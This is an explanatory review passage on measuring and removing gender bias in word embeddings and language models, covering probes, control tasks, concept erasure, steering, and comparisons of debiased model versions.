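All seven models date from 2021 or earlier, but newer ones can be just as crowded. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured average cosines of 0.99 in Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) found averages of 0.74 to 0.94 in three code models, even in their least crowded layers. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-120B was about 60 times as anisotropic as the next of the six large models it compared. The last two studies subtracted the average vector before computing cosines, but this may not be enough if the dominant dimensions also vary between words.

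Holmström and colleagues also tested what information the dominant directions contain. In some layers of Qwen3, two directions accounted for 98% of the variance. A classifier that saw only those two did no better than chance at telling which of ten languages a text was in, while one that saw all the remaining directions was right 96% to 99% of the time. Information about language therefore lay almost entirely outside the dominant directions. The study didn't test gender or any other social concept, but if gender behaves like language in these models, raw cosines could miss most of it, and whitening would help.

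The same study found no sign that crowding harms the models themselves. Qwen3 and SmolLM3 had some of the most crowded vector spaces of the 21 models and were also the best at applying what they had learned from English examples to other languages.

None of these studies of newer models ran WEAT both with and without a correction, so it is still unknown how much crowding distorts concept tests in current large models. Because of this possible distortion, Zhang and colleagues used projections instead of cosines in their study of Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. A component that all words share adds the same amount to every projection, so it cancels when one group is compared with another. A dominant dimension that varies between words can still affect the result if the direction used for the projection includes it.

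Results from a small model may not hold even for a larger version of the same model. Wolfe and colleagues found average cosine similarities of 0.97 to 0.99 between word sets in the smallest GPT-2, but 0.18 to 0.49 in the largest. The flower, instrument and career tests all gave the expected results in the largest model without correction.

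## Training a classifier to find a concept in the embeddings

A classifier can learn which directions in a crowded vector space matter and ignore the others, as one did for the language of a text in Qwen3. To study social concepts, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property such as gender from a model's vectors. Probing has become one of the main ways to analyse language models, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its limitations.

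### How a linear probe works

The researcher first collects labelled examples, such as the vectors of male names with the label 1 and of female names with the label 0. The most common linear probe is logistic regression, which turns a vector $x$ into a probability:

$$p(\text{male} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the list of weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the correct labels get high probabilities. The weights form a concept direction like those in the earlier section on scoring words, except that the classifier learns this one from the labels. With $w = (3, -3)$ and $b = 0$, the vector for "engineer" from the earlier example, (0.94, 0.34), scores 1.8, which gives a probability of 0.86 for "male".

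The researcher then tests the probe on held-out examples, which weren't used in training. Accuracy is the share of these that the probe labels correctly. Many studies instead report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. If two male names score 2 and 1 and two female names score 1.5 and 0, the male name scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. The AUC doesn't require a dividing line between "male" and "female", which is useful because the zero point of a gender direction is often in the wrong place.

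A probe score and an association score measure different things. If a probe separates male from female names perfectly, the two groups have different vectors, as they would in any useful embedding, but male names are not necessarily closer to "executive" than female names are. To test for that stereotype with a probe, researchers have to train it on words with a definite gender and apply it to occupations, as the Dutch study of job titles did. They then measure the stereotype by where the probe places the occupations, and use its accuracy on gendered words only to check that it works.

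### Gender that survives debiasing

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) used classifiers to check two attempts at debiasing, or changing embeddings to reduce their associations with a social group. Bolukbasi and colleagues had set the gender projection of every neutral word to zero. Zhao and colleagues had trained a version of GloVe to concentrate gender in the last number of each vector, so that users could drop that number. Both teams had measured bias by projecting words onto a gender direction, and by that measure they had succeeded.

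Gonen and Goldberg left out words such as "mother" and took the 5,000 remaining words with the strongest gender projections in the original vectors, half of them male-leaning and half female-leaning. They trained a classifier on 1,000 of these words and tested it on the other 4,000. They also used an algorithm to sort the 1,000 words with the strongest projections into two clusters without labels.

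| Embedding | Classifier accuracy before → after | Match between clusters and gender before → after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bolukbasi and colleagues' method | 98.25% → 88.88% | 99.9% → 92.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues' GloVe | 98.65% → 96.53% | 100% → 85.6% |

(The classifier could draw curved boundaries, so these are not scores for a linear probe.)

A word's vector can have no gender projection and still show which gender the word was associated with before debiasing. Suppose, for example, that the first number in each vector is its gender projection and the second separates caring work from work at sea. "Nurse" is at (−0.5, 0.8), "nanny" at (−0.4, 0.7), "captain" at (0.5, −0.8) and "sailor" at (0.4, −0.7). Debiasing sets all the first numbers to zero, so no word is closer to "he" than to "she". But the second number is still positive for "nurse" and "nanny" and negative for "captain" and "sailor",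 so a classifier trained only on "nurse" and "captain" will correctly label "nanny" as female and "sailor" as male.

The same thing happened with real occupations. Gonen and Goldberg counted how many of each occupation's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' vectors, the correlation between this count and the occupation's original gender score fell only from 0.75 to 0.61 after debiasing. Some cosine tests also still found the bias. The career test remained highly significant in both embeddings when it used first names as the male and female words. Only the cosines with the direction that the developers had removed no longer showed bias.

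It is less clear how much of this is bias. The most male-leaning words included "rookie" and "training camp", and the most female-leaning included "bra" and "breastfeeding", so a classifier could do well by separating sport from clothing and childcare. The test also used only words that leaned strongly male or female, and accuracy would presumably be lower on ordinary words. Gonen and Goldberg would reply that these topics are the problem, because a program that screens résumés could learn to prefer men by picking up on such words, even if it never uses a pronoun. This is a good argument against calling the vectors gender-neutral, but it also implies that an embedding could pass their test only by losing some true information about which words belong together.

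### Probes that succeed too easily

A probe can also score well by memorising. If "Amy" appears in 50 training sentences and 10 test sentences, a probe may learn that vectors for "Amy" get the label "female", without finding anything that "Amy" shares with other female names.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes can memorise. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from ELMo vectors. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label out of the same 45, and the word kept that label wherever it appeared. Since the labels mean nothing, a probe can learn them only word by word. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

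| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network was barely better than the linear probe at the real task but far better at learning the meaningless control task, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. The control also changed the comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4), perhaps because the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise.

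*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such a control is unlike natural language, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has to keep one label in the control. The best possible model for the control therefore just memorises each word's label. This problem seems less serious for gender, because most names keep one gender. A researcher could give each name a random gender and train the same probe again. If she instead tests the probe on words left out of the training set, as Gonen and Goldberg did, no probe can beat chance on the control, and memorised words can't explain a high score on the real labels.

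Controls can target other shortcuts too. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which of a model's internal states would lead to a correct answer when transplanted. States from early positions in the model's reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe might have learned only to recognise position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes' AUC was higher than the control's by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 and 0.26 in Qwen2.5. For a gender probe, the equivalent would be to shuffle labels within each sentence template.

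A probe can also score well without finding a concept if one answer is much more common than the others. Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, trained probes to predict whether a model would give a stereotyped answer, the opposite answer or "unknown" to questions about gender. For Qwen2.5-32B, the probes matched the model's answers almost perfectly on two sets of questions, but they discarded these results. On one of the sets, the model had answered "unknown" 99.9% of the time, so a probe that always predicted "unknown" would have matched nearly every answer. They take the high scores of most other probes as evidence that hidden states encode gender bias. A weaker conclusion is safer, because a model computes its answer from its hidden states, so a probe may be able to predict the answer whatever caused it.

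### Probes that miss what is there

A low score can also mislead. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, tested six models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5-7B, for gender, race, religion and age. For each attribute, they wrote 340 pairs of sentences that differed only in a marker such as "man" or "woman", and averaged each sentence's vectors from a middle layer. When every sentence had a marker, logistic regression reached an AUC of 1.000 in all 24 combinations of model and attribute. After they replaced 70% of the sentences with randomly labelled ones about a "person", the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, although the models were the same.

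Their formula for the best possible AUC explains the drop. It uses two quantities. The purity $\alpha$ is the share of sentences with a marker. The separation $s$ is the distance between the average vectors of the two marked groups, measured in standard deviations within the groups and adjusted for correlations between dimensions. If the vectors in each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and the neutral sentences are centred halfway between the groups, then

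$$\text{AUC}_{\max} = \alpha^2\, \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right) + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\, \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2\sqrt{2}}\right) + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The three terms cover the possible pairings of a random positive with a random negative example. For a separation of 8 and a purity of 0.3, they are:

- Both sentences have a marker in 9% of pairings. $\Phi(5.66)$ is almost exactly 1, so the probe ranks nearly all of these correctly, which contributes 0.090.
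- Only one has a marker in 42% of pairings. The distance is now half as large, and $\Phi(2.83)$ is 0.998, which contributes 0.419.
- Neither has a marker in 49% of pairings. The probe can only guess, which contributes 0.245.

The total is 0.754. Qwen2.5-7B had a measured separation of 8.3 for gender and an actual AUC of 0.69. The actual scores were lower than the formula's maximum because the probes had to learn from only 300 sentences. Under these assumptions, a more powerful classifier wouldn't help, since the maximum applies to every classifier. On the real vectors, neural networks and classifiers with curved boundaries mostly did worse than the linear probe.

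The drop follows almost directly from the random labels, which no classifier can predict. An AUC of 0.70 may therefore mean that a model represents gender weakly, or that it represents gender very clearly but most of the test sentences don't mention it. Any separation above about 4 gives an AUC near 1, so AUC doesn't distinguish Qwen's separation of 8 for gender from the largest GPT-2's 40 for age. Using templates for the sentences also inflates the separation. When Hai and Li had a language model paraphrase the sentences, Qwen's separation for gender fell from 8.3 to 2.8, while the AUC was still 0.98.

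#### How many sentences a probe needs

By chance alone, the AUC on $n$ held-out sentences, half from each group, varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{3n}$. With 100 sentences this is 0.058, so an AUC of 0.55 is no evidence of anything. To detect a real signal reliably, the researcher needs at least

$$n \ge \frac{(z_1 + z_2)^2}{3\,(\text{AUC}_{\max} - 0.5)^2}$$

Here $z_1$ and $z_2$ depend on the error rates she accepts. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real signal, they add up to 2.49. Hai and Li also give a short form:

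$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.05\,(z_1 + z_2)}{s\,\alpha}\right)^2$$

The short form assumes that the AUC rises in proportion to the separation, which is true only when the separation is small. At a separation of 8 and a purity of 0.3, the same assumption would imply an AUC of 1.18, which is impossible. Using these error rates, the two rules give:

| Separation | Purity | General rule | Short form |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
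| 0.5 | 0.30 | 1,174 | 1,155 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 32 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 875 | 162 |

All the separations that Hai and Li measured with templates were above 8, so anyone auditing such a model should use the general rule. Even that is a minimum, because it assumes the best possible probe. Cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, makes chance results vary more, so Hai and Li recommend roughly doubling the number of sentences. Repeating the cross-validation with five random splits doesn't give five independent results. When Hai and Li treated the results as independent, pure noise passed their 5% test 22% to 37% of the time.

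#### Stereotypes in neutral sentences

Hai and Li also applied their gender probes to neutral sentences about 16 occupations that a published list classifies as mostly male or mostly female. The probes were trained only on sentences with gender markers, but they ranked the occupations in the stereotypical direction, with AUCs from 0.69 to 0.87. This result is much closer to an association test than the perfect scores are, because it links gender to work.

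A new probe trained on those neutral sentences scored 1.000 in every model. Hai and Li conclude that the vectors fully encode the occupational stereotypes, which may be too strong. In their main experiments, they held out combinations of an occupation and a sentence frame, so the same occupation could appear in both the training and the test sentences. If they did so here, the probe could have memorised the label for each of the 16 occupations, and a control probe trained on random occupation labels would probably have scored well too.

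### Erasing a concept

If a probe can find gender in a set of vectors, a researcher can use the probe's own direction to remove it. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, do this repeatedly, because the first probe rarely finds everything. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender.
2. Subtract from every vector its component along the classifier's direction, so that this classifier becomes useless.
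3. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors, and continue until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

On GloVe vectors of strongly gendered words, 35 rounds of INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49%. Removing ten learned directions reduced it to 54%, while removing the differences between ten hand-picked pairs such as "she" and "he" reduced it only to 81%. The three gender tests from the original WEAT study, with names as the gendered words, were no longer significant after INLP. However, a small neural network could still recover the words' gender with 85% accuracy, although another nonlinear classifier, of the type Gonen and Goldberg had used, did no better than chance.

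INLP removes many directions (Ravfogel and colleagues trained 300 classifiers for BERT's 768-dimensional vectors), and this may destroy other information. *LEACE* (2023) presents a method that removes only one when the concept has two groups. It rests on a proof that a linear predictor can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the groups have the same average vector. The measure of success here is a convex loss, such as the one that logistic regression minimises. For two groups, the general formula reduces to

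$$r(x) = x - \frac{\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)}{\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta}\; \Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the group averages, $\mu$ is the overall average and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of all the vectors. This moves both group averages to $\mu$ and changes the vectors as little as possible on average.

The guarantee doesn't extend to AUC. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still be informative by AUC when both groups have the same average. For example, suppose every female word scores 0, nine out of ten male words score −1, and the tenth scores 9. Both averages are 0, but a random female word outscores a random male word 90% of the time.

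Erasing gender across a whole dataset can also leave it readable within part of the data. *LEACE* describes an experiment in which a classifier predicted people's professions from BERT vectors of their short biographies. The researchers compared how often it was right about women and about men in the same profession. Erasing gender reduced the typical gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while overall accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But retraining the classifier on the erased vectors raised the gap to 0.158. A likely reason, which Ravfogel and colleagues had warned about, is that gender can be unreadable across all biographies and still readable among nurses alone.

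### Testing whether the model uses the information

A model may hold information in its vectors that its later layers ignore. To find out, researchers change the vectors while the model is running and see whether its output changes. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies the choice of language and not gender, has simple formulas for both kinds of change. If $h$ is a vector inside the model and $d$ is a concept direction of length 1, then removing and adding the concept are

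$$h' = h - \big((h - \mu) \cdot d\big)\, d \qquad \text{and} \qquad h' = h + k\,\delta\, d$$

where $\mu$ is an average vector, $\delta$ is the typical distance between the two groups along $d$, and $k$ sets the strength. Almost any disturbance will change a model's output somewhat, so the study also adds random directions of the same length. Only a larger or more specific effect than theirs is evidence about the concept.

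*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used INLP in this way on grammatical properties in BERT. A probe's accuracy on a property was unrelated to how much BERT's word predictions depended on that property. *LEACE* describes a similar test on larger models, in which information about parts of speech was erased at every layer. In the smallest LLaMA model, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. A cruder erasure method raised it to 3.24, so part of a concept's apparent importance can come from damage done by the erasure method.

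Erasure tests are harder to interpret for gender than for symptoms. Erasing a symptom from the embedding of a medical text gives a vector for a patient without the symptom, but erasing gender from the embedding of a text about a woman gives a vector somewhere between female and male, which may not correspond to any ordinary person. *LIBERTy* (2026) therefore treats erasing gender as ill-defined and uses LEACE only for symptoms. Changing one gender into the other, instead of erasing gender, avoids this problem.

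*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports such a change in Llama-2-7B. The researchers altered a vector just before the model's output stage and checked whether words of the new gender became more likely than words of the old one. They then trained new probes on the altered vectors to see whether these could still predict the original gender and the person's profession.

| Change to the vectors | New gender preferred | Original gender recovered | Profession recovered |
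|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 78.1% | 56.2% |
| Adding a gender direction | 92.6% | 99.3% | 56.2% |
| The study's nonlinear method | 99.2% | 63.3% | 49.5% |

Adding a direction changed the preferred gender in most cases, so the output stage does use something along that direction. But the original gender became easier for a probe to recover, probably because the method pushes male and female vectors in opposite directions and overshoots, so the two groups swap sides and end up farther apart than before. A probe trained afterwards only has to learn the swap. The nonlinear method hid the original gender better but lost some information about professions. A probe's success after an intervention therefore doesn't show that the intervention failed, because the model's output can change even when a probe can still find the original concept.

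### A name and a style

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, compared two signs of gender in requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote each request in two styles, one with features that linguists associate with women, such as "maybe", "isn't it?" and "we", and one with features they associate with men. The researchers also added an instruction to sign off with a typically male or female name. Linear probes on Llama-3.2-3B distinguished the two styles with an accuracy of 0.988, but identified the gender of the name with an accuracy of only 0.717.

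The probes scored far higher on the style than on the name, but this may not mean that the model represents the style more clearly. The name score is still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the vectors did contain information about the names. The probes used an average over all the words of a request. The name is only one of those words, whereas the style affects many, so averaging may have diluted the information about the name, much as in Hai and Li's mixed sentences. The name score could also be too high. There were only 20 names, and the description of the cross-validation doesn't mention keeping whole names out of training, so a probe may have memorised the genders of some of them. A control that gave the 20 names random genders would show how much a probe can memorise.

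A probe can score 0.988 by detecting "maybe" and "we", or any other habit of GPT-4's rewriting, so the score doesn't show that the model represents the writer as a woman or a man. Strangely, all the probes were at chance on the model's lowest layer, where the average of the word vectors should already reveal whether a request contains "maybe". The vectors from that layer may not be the ones the researchers intended to use.

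Neither score shows how the information affects the models' output, so Van Koevering and Field also looked at the models' replies. Requests in the style associated with women got plainer and less formal replies, while the gender of the name had no significant effect. This fits the difference between the probe scores, but the name results apparently come from GPT-4 and the probes from Llama. An intervention in Llama gives more direct evidence. Adding the style probe's direction at layer 5 made the model's writing more hesitant, which shows that the direction affects its output. This worked only within a narrow range of strengths, beyond which the text became incoherent, so the direction probably contains more than style.

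## Comparing models on the same concepts

Most people who run concept tests are comparing two models. A developer might fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular job) or try to debias it, then run the same word sets through the old and new versions to see what changed. The calculations are the same as for a single model, but the developer also has to decide which differences are meaningful.

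### Why raw vectors don't line up

Two models cannot be compared by measuring how far a word's vector moves from one to the other, because nothing in training fixes the overall orientation of the vectors. Suppose a second model had the same vectors as the first, but rotated by 90 degrees. The vector for "John" would move from (4, 3) to (−3, 4), and the cosine between its old and new vectors would be 0. But the cosine between any two words would be the same in both models.

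In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) compared two static embeddings, word2vec and FastText, on about 20,000 shared words. A word's vectors in the two models had an average cosine of 0.01. Within each model, they then described each word by its cosines with the same 300 randomly chosen words, called anchors. The two descriptions of a word had an average cosine of 0.86. Part of that figure may come from a general tendency for cosines to be positive. But the closest match for a word's description in the other model was usually the same word, so words that resemble each other in one model largely do so in the other.

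Fine-tuning starts from the old model's weights, so it probably scrambles the vectors much less than training from scratch does, though they can still drift together by an unknown amount. Rotating or rescaling the space doesn't affect WEAT's d or other scores that use only cosines within one model, because neither changes an angle. But adding the same vector to every word does change the cosines, and fine-tuning can make a space more or less crowded without affecting any particular concept. Scores also vary randomly between training runs, and Brunet and colleagues found that retraining on the same text could shift d by 0.1 or 0.2.

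### A tool for comparing versions of BERT

Sevastjanova and colleagues built their tool for this kind of comparison. They reviewed earlier work and interviewed two language researchers, who were also co-authors of the paper, so the interviews mainly reflect the team's own goals. The two researchers wanted to compare models and layers, see whether the two sides of a concept separate and where concepts overlap, and find words in unexpected places. They also wanted to know whether any of this affects a model's predictions.

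The tool covers the original BERT and five versions that each add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original weights unchanged. One adapter reduces gender bias, three classify reviews as positive or negative, and one recognises names of people and places. The tool stores ten concepts as pairs of word lists, including male and female names, good and bad human qualities, and countries with high and low GDP. For each word, it computes a context-0 embedding and an average embedding over up to 300 sentences from Yelp reviews, at each of the 12 layers.

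Users can then look at the concepts in three ways:

- The similarity view places each word by its average cosine with the two sides of a reference concept, such as male and female pronouns. Words on the diagonal are equally similar to both.
- The projection view squeezes the vectors into a two-dimensional map. Such maps can come out rotated or flipped, so instead of laying one on top of the other, the tool counts how many of a word's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models.
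- The prediction view runs the review classifiers on the sentences that contain each word and plots the share they label negative. One classifier, trained on film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, gave that label more often than another, called sst-2, to sentences with words for human qualities, good or bad.

The similarity view has an advantage over WEAT because it shows two averages instead of only their difference. If fine-tuning moves every word closer to female pronouns, WEAT's d may stay the same, but all the points visibly shift.

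On a map of the name recogniser's context-0 embeddings, people's names and countries formed four clusters instead of two, with rare names such as "Nevaeh" and long country names such as "Trinidad and Tobago" in clusters of their own. BERT splits such words into fragments, and Sevastjanova and colleagues suspect that averaging the fragments' embeddings produced the extra clusters.

### One debiased model, two answers

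The debiasing adapter came from Lauscher, Lüken and Glavaš (2021), in *Sustainable Modular Debiasing of Language Models*. They took sentences from Wikipedia and books, made a second copy with 193 pairs of gendered words swapped ("he" for "she", "actor" for "actress"), and trained the adapter on both copies. Then they compared the result with the original BERT on five measures:

| Measure | Original | Debiased | Ideal |
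|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WEAT for mathematics, arts and gender, context-0 embeddings | 0.79 | −0.98 | 0 |
| Gender gap in word probabilities for professions | 1.33 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Likely words shared by sentences about male and female names | 81% | 89% | 100% |
| Gap in judged similarity between sentences about men and women | 0.313 | 0.121 | 0 |
| "Neutral" answers to questions where gender settles nothing | 1.0% | 12.7% | 100% |

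Four measures improved in the debiased model, but WEAT went from an insignificant stereotype to a larger effect in the opposite direction. The WEAT result also depended on which layers the vectors came from. Averages over the upper layers were neutral in the original model but showed a reversed stereotype in the debiased model. The debiased model's most neutral vectors came from its lowest layers.

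Sevastjanova and colleagues examined the same adapter using both context-0 embeddings and vectors from real sentences. In the upper layers, the context-0 embeddings of most names, even male ones, had moved closer to female pronouns than to male ones, and so had those of country names. In the vectors from real sentences, male and female names were each closer to pronouns of the same gender in the original BERT, but this separation had disappeared in the debiased version. They conclude that the reversed bias is an artefact of context-0 embeddings.

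This is probably right, because the adapter was trained only on sentences, and that training did not control how it would handle a word alone. The sst-2 classifier supports this explanation. Its training examples include phrases of only one or two words, and it was the only version in which context-0 embeddings of names separated by gender. Context-0 embeddings may be adequate for the original model but misleading for the fine-tuned one, so researchers comparing two versions of a model should take embeddings from the kind of text the model was trained on and will have to process.

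It is less clear why the words drifted towards female pronouns in particular. The order of training may be the cause. Lauscher and colleagues trained the adapter first on the original sentences and then on the swapped ones. "He" is over three times as common as "she" in Wikipedia, so "she" would be more common in the swapped copy, which the adapter learned from last. Retraining on the two copies shuffled together would test this.

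The drift can't fully explain the WEAT result either. If all words had moved towards female words by the same amount, the change would have cancelled out. Mathematics and arts words must have moved by different amounts, and the plots of names and countries don't show why.

Sevastjanova and colleagues also claim too much when they say that the adapter eliminated gender information from the contextual vectors. Their evidence is a plot of average cosines and a two-dimensional map, but gender information can remain in directions that neither shows, as Gonen and Goldberg found in static embeddings. A probe would be a better test, and the researchers interviewed by Sevastjanova and colleagues suggested adding probes to the tool. The other measures also suggest that gender information remains, since the debiased model still had a gender gap of 0.39 for professions.

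Further training can also undo debiasing. The model with 12.7% neutral answers had been fully fine-tuned on the question task, which also changed the debiasing adapter. When Lauscher and colleagues froze that adapter and trained a second one for the task, neutral answers rose to 55.7%, while accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 84.1% to 81.3%. Developers should therefore test a debiased model again after fine-tuning it.

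### Describing sentences by their distance from anchors

Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, used anchors to measure whether fine-tuning has changed a model's associations with a social group. Their method needs four sets of short sentences: 50 neutral ones about the group ("... go to the park"), 100 positive ones, 100 negative ones and 1,000 neutral anchors. It works as follows:

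1. Run every sentence through the model and average the final-layer vectors of its tokens to get an embedding $e(x)$.
2. Describe each sentence by its cosines with the anchors $a_1, \dots, a_m$:

$$r(x) = \big(\cos(e(x), e(a_1)),\; \dots,\; \cos(e(x), e(a_m))\big)$$

3. Measure how much closer the group's sentences $T$ lie to the positive sentences $P$ than to the negative sentences $N$, using ordinary distance between the descriptions:

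$$B = \operatorname{mean}_{s \in T}\Big[\operatorname{mean}_{n \in N} \lVert r(s) - r(n) \rVert - \operatorname{mean}_{p \in P} \lVert r(s) - r(p) \rVert\Big]$$

4. Do the same with the other model and subtract:

$$\Delta B = B_{\text{fine-tuned}} - B_{\text{original}}$$

For example, suppose there are two anchors. A sentence about the group is at (0.5, 0.4), a positive sentence is at (0.6, 0.4) and a negative one is at (0.3, 0.4). The group's sentence is 0.1 from the positive sentence and 0.2 from the negative one, so $B$ is 0.1. If fine-tuning moves the group's sentence to (0.4, 0.4) and leaves the others in place, $B$ becomes −0.1 and $\Delta B$ is −0.2. A negative shift means the group has moved towards the negative sentences.

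#### How well the shift tracks outputs

To test the method, Jeliński and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models on 8,000 harmless examples and, separately, on 8,000 examples from a deliberately harmful set. They then mixed the weights of the two versions in five proportions, which gave seven versions of each model. They did this once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights. For each version and social group, they compared $\Delta B$ with the change in harmful replies (WildGuardMix), in agreement with stereotypes (DecodingTrust) or in toxic text (ToxiGen). The table gives the correlations, and asterisks mark the significant ones. The correlations should be negative, because $\Delta B$ falls as bias rises.

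| Measure of outputs | Fine-tuning | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WildGuardMix | Full | −0.67* | −0.68* | −0.37* |
| | LoRA | −0.61* | −0.65* | −0.04 |
| DecodingTrust | Full | −0.82* | −0.84* | −0.34* |
| | LoRA | −0.77* | −0.75* | −0.14 |
| ToxiGen | Full | −0.19 | −0.62* | −0.31* |
| | LoRA | −0.43* | −0.50* | −0.25* |

The correlation was significant in 15 of the 18 settings. Mistral's result on ToxiGen may be weak because its more harmful versions had all reached about the same high level of toxicity. Gemma had the weakest correlation in five of the six rows, including all four for WildGuardMix and DecodingTrust. Jeliński and colleagues think its smaller size is the most likely reason, but they compared only three models, which differ in many other ways.

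These correlations are encouraging, but the test was easier than it looks. The seven versions lie on a line between one harmless model and one harmful one, so anything that changes steadily along that line will correlate with bias. A measure of how far Llama's vectors had moved, regardless of whether the direction was good or bad, had a correlation of 0.67 on WildGuardMix, almost the same as $\Delta B$'s 0.68. On DecodingTrust, the distance measure did clearly worse than $\Delta B$ (0.54 against 0.84), which is better evidence that the direction of the shift matters. The significance tests also treat the versions as independent, although five of the seven are mixtures of the other two.

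$\Delta B$ did better than SEAT, which had a correlation of −0.45 on both benchmarks. Jeliński and colleagues argue that fine-tuning changes the geometry of the space, so SEAT scores from two models aren't comparable. That can't be the whole reason, because SEAT also uses only cosines within each model. Rotating one space to fit the other didn't help, and a version of SEAT that did this was close to chance at detecting the more biased models.

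A more likely reason is that the anchors change which differences count. If $\hat s$, $\hat p$ and $\hat a_i$ are the sentence vectors scaled to length 1, then

$$\lVert r(s) - r(p) \rVert^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big(\hat a_i \cdot (\hat s - \hat p)\big)^2$$

A difference between two sentences therefore adds more to the distance if it lies along directions in which many anchors point. This fits the finding that neutral sentences about the same social groups worked better as anchors than single words or general instructions. This weighting is nearly the opposite of whitening, which reduces the influence of the strongest directions, so trying both on the same models would be useful. Adding anchors also increases the distances under this formula, so shifts are comparable only if they come from the same anchor set.

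The method takes about three minutes per model, while the output tests take from 9 minutes to over two and a half hours. Retraining Llama with other random seeds barely changed the result (standard deviation 0.003), and rewording the sentences had little effect on how well the shift detected biased versions. Choosing a threshold is harder. In Llama, $\Delta B$ averaged 0.291 after harmless training and −0.051 after harmful training. A developer with only one fine-tuned model might well dismiss a shift of −0.05 as too small to matter.

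### Judging whether debiasing worked

Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, compared five debiasing methods:

- Counterfactual data augmentation trains the model further on Wikipedia with words such as "he" and "she" swapped.
- Dropout also trains it further on Wikipedia, with more of the network randomly switched off at each step.
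- INLP removes the directions that classifiers use to detect gender.
- SentenceDebias removes the main directions along which sentences differ after a swap of gendered words.
- Self-Debias leaves the model alone and lowers the probability of words that the model would favour if told to discriminate.

They judged the methods by SEAT and by two collections of sentences, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. For these, the score is how often the model gives a stereotype a higher probability than its opposite, and 50% means no preference. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. These are the results for gender, with SEAT averaged over six tests without regard to sign:

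| Model | SEAT | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | Perplexity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT | 0.620 | 60.3% | 57.3% | 4.5 |
| + augmentation | 0.722 | 59.6% | 56.1% | 4.1 |
| + Dropout | 0.765 | 60.7% | 55.3% | 4.2 |
| + INLP | 0.204 | 57.3% | 51.2% | 6.2 |
| + SentenceDebias | 0.434 | 59.4% | 52.3% | 4.5 |
| + Self-Debias | – | 59.3% | 52.3% | 5.5 |
| GPT-2 | 0.113 | 62.7% | 56.9% | 30.2 |
| + augmentation | 0.480 | 64.0% | 56.9% | 35.3 |
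| + Dropout | 0.476 | 63.4% | 57.6% | 37.4 |
| + INLP | 0.119 | 60.2% | 53.4% | 42.5 |
| + SentenceDebias | 0.251 | 56.1% | 56.1% | 65.5 |
| + Self-Debias | – | 60.8% | 56.1% | 31.9 |

The table gives no simple ranking. Augmentation made BERT look more biased on SEAT and less biased on the other two tests. SentenceDebias brought GPT-2 closest to 50% on StereoSet, the ideal score, but also more than doubled its perplexity. A model that picked words at random would also score 50%, so some of the improvement may only mean that GPT-2 became worse at language.

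Every debiasing method that could be tested with SEAT raised GPT-2's score, but the original model showed no significant effect on any of the six tests, so there was no measured bias to remove. Augmentation and Dropout also gave suspiciously similar results, differing by at most about 0.03 on each test, even though only augmentation changes anything about gender. Both versions received extra training on Wikipedia, which most likely raised the scores. A third copy of GPT-2 with the same extra training but no debiasing would separate the effect of the training from that of the debiasing, and any before-and-after comparison benefits from such a control.

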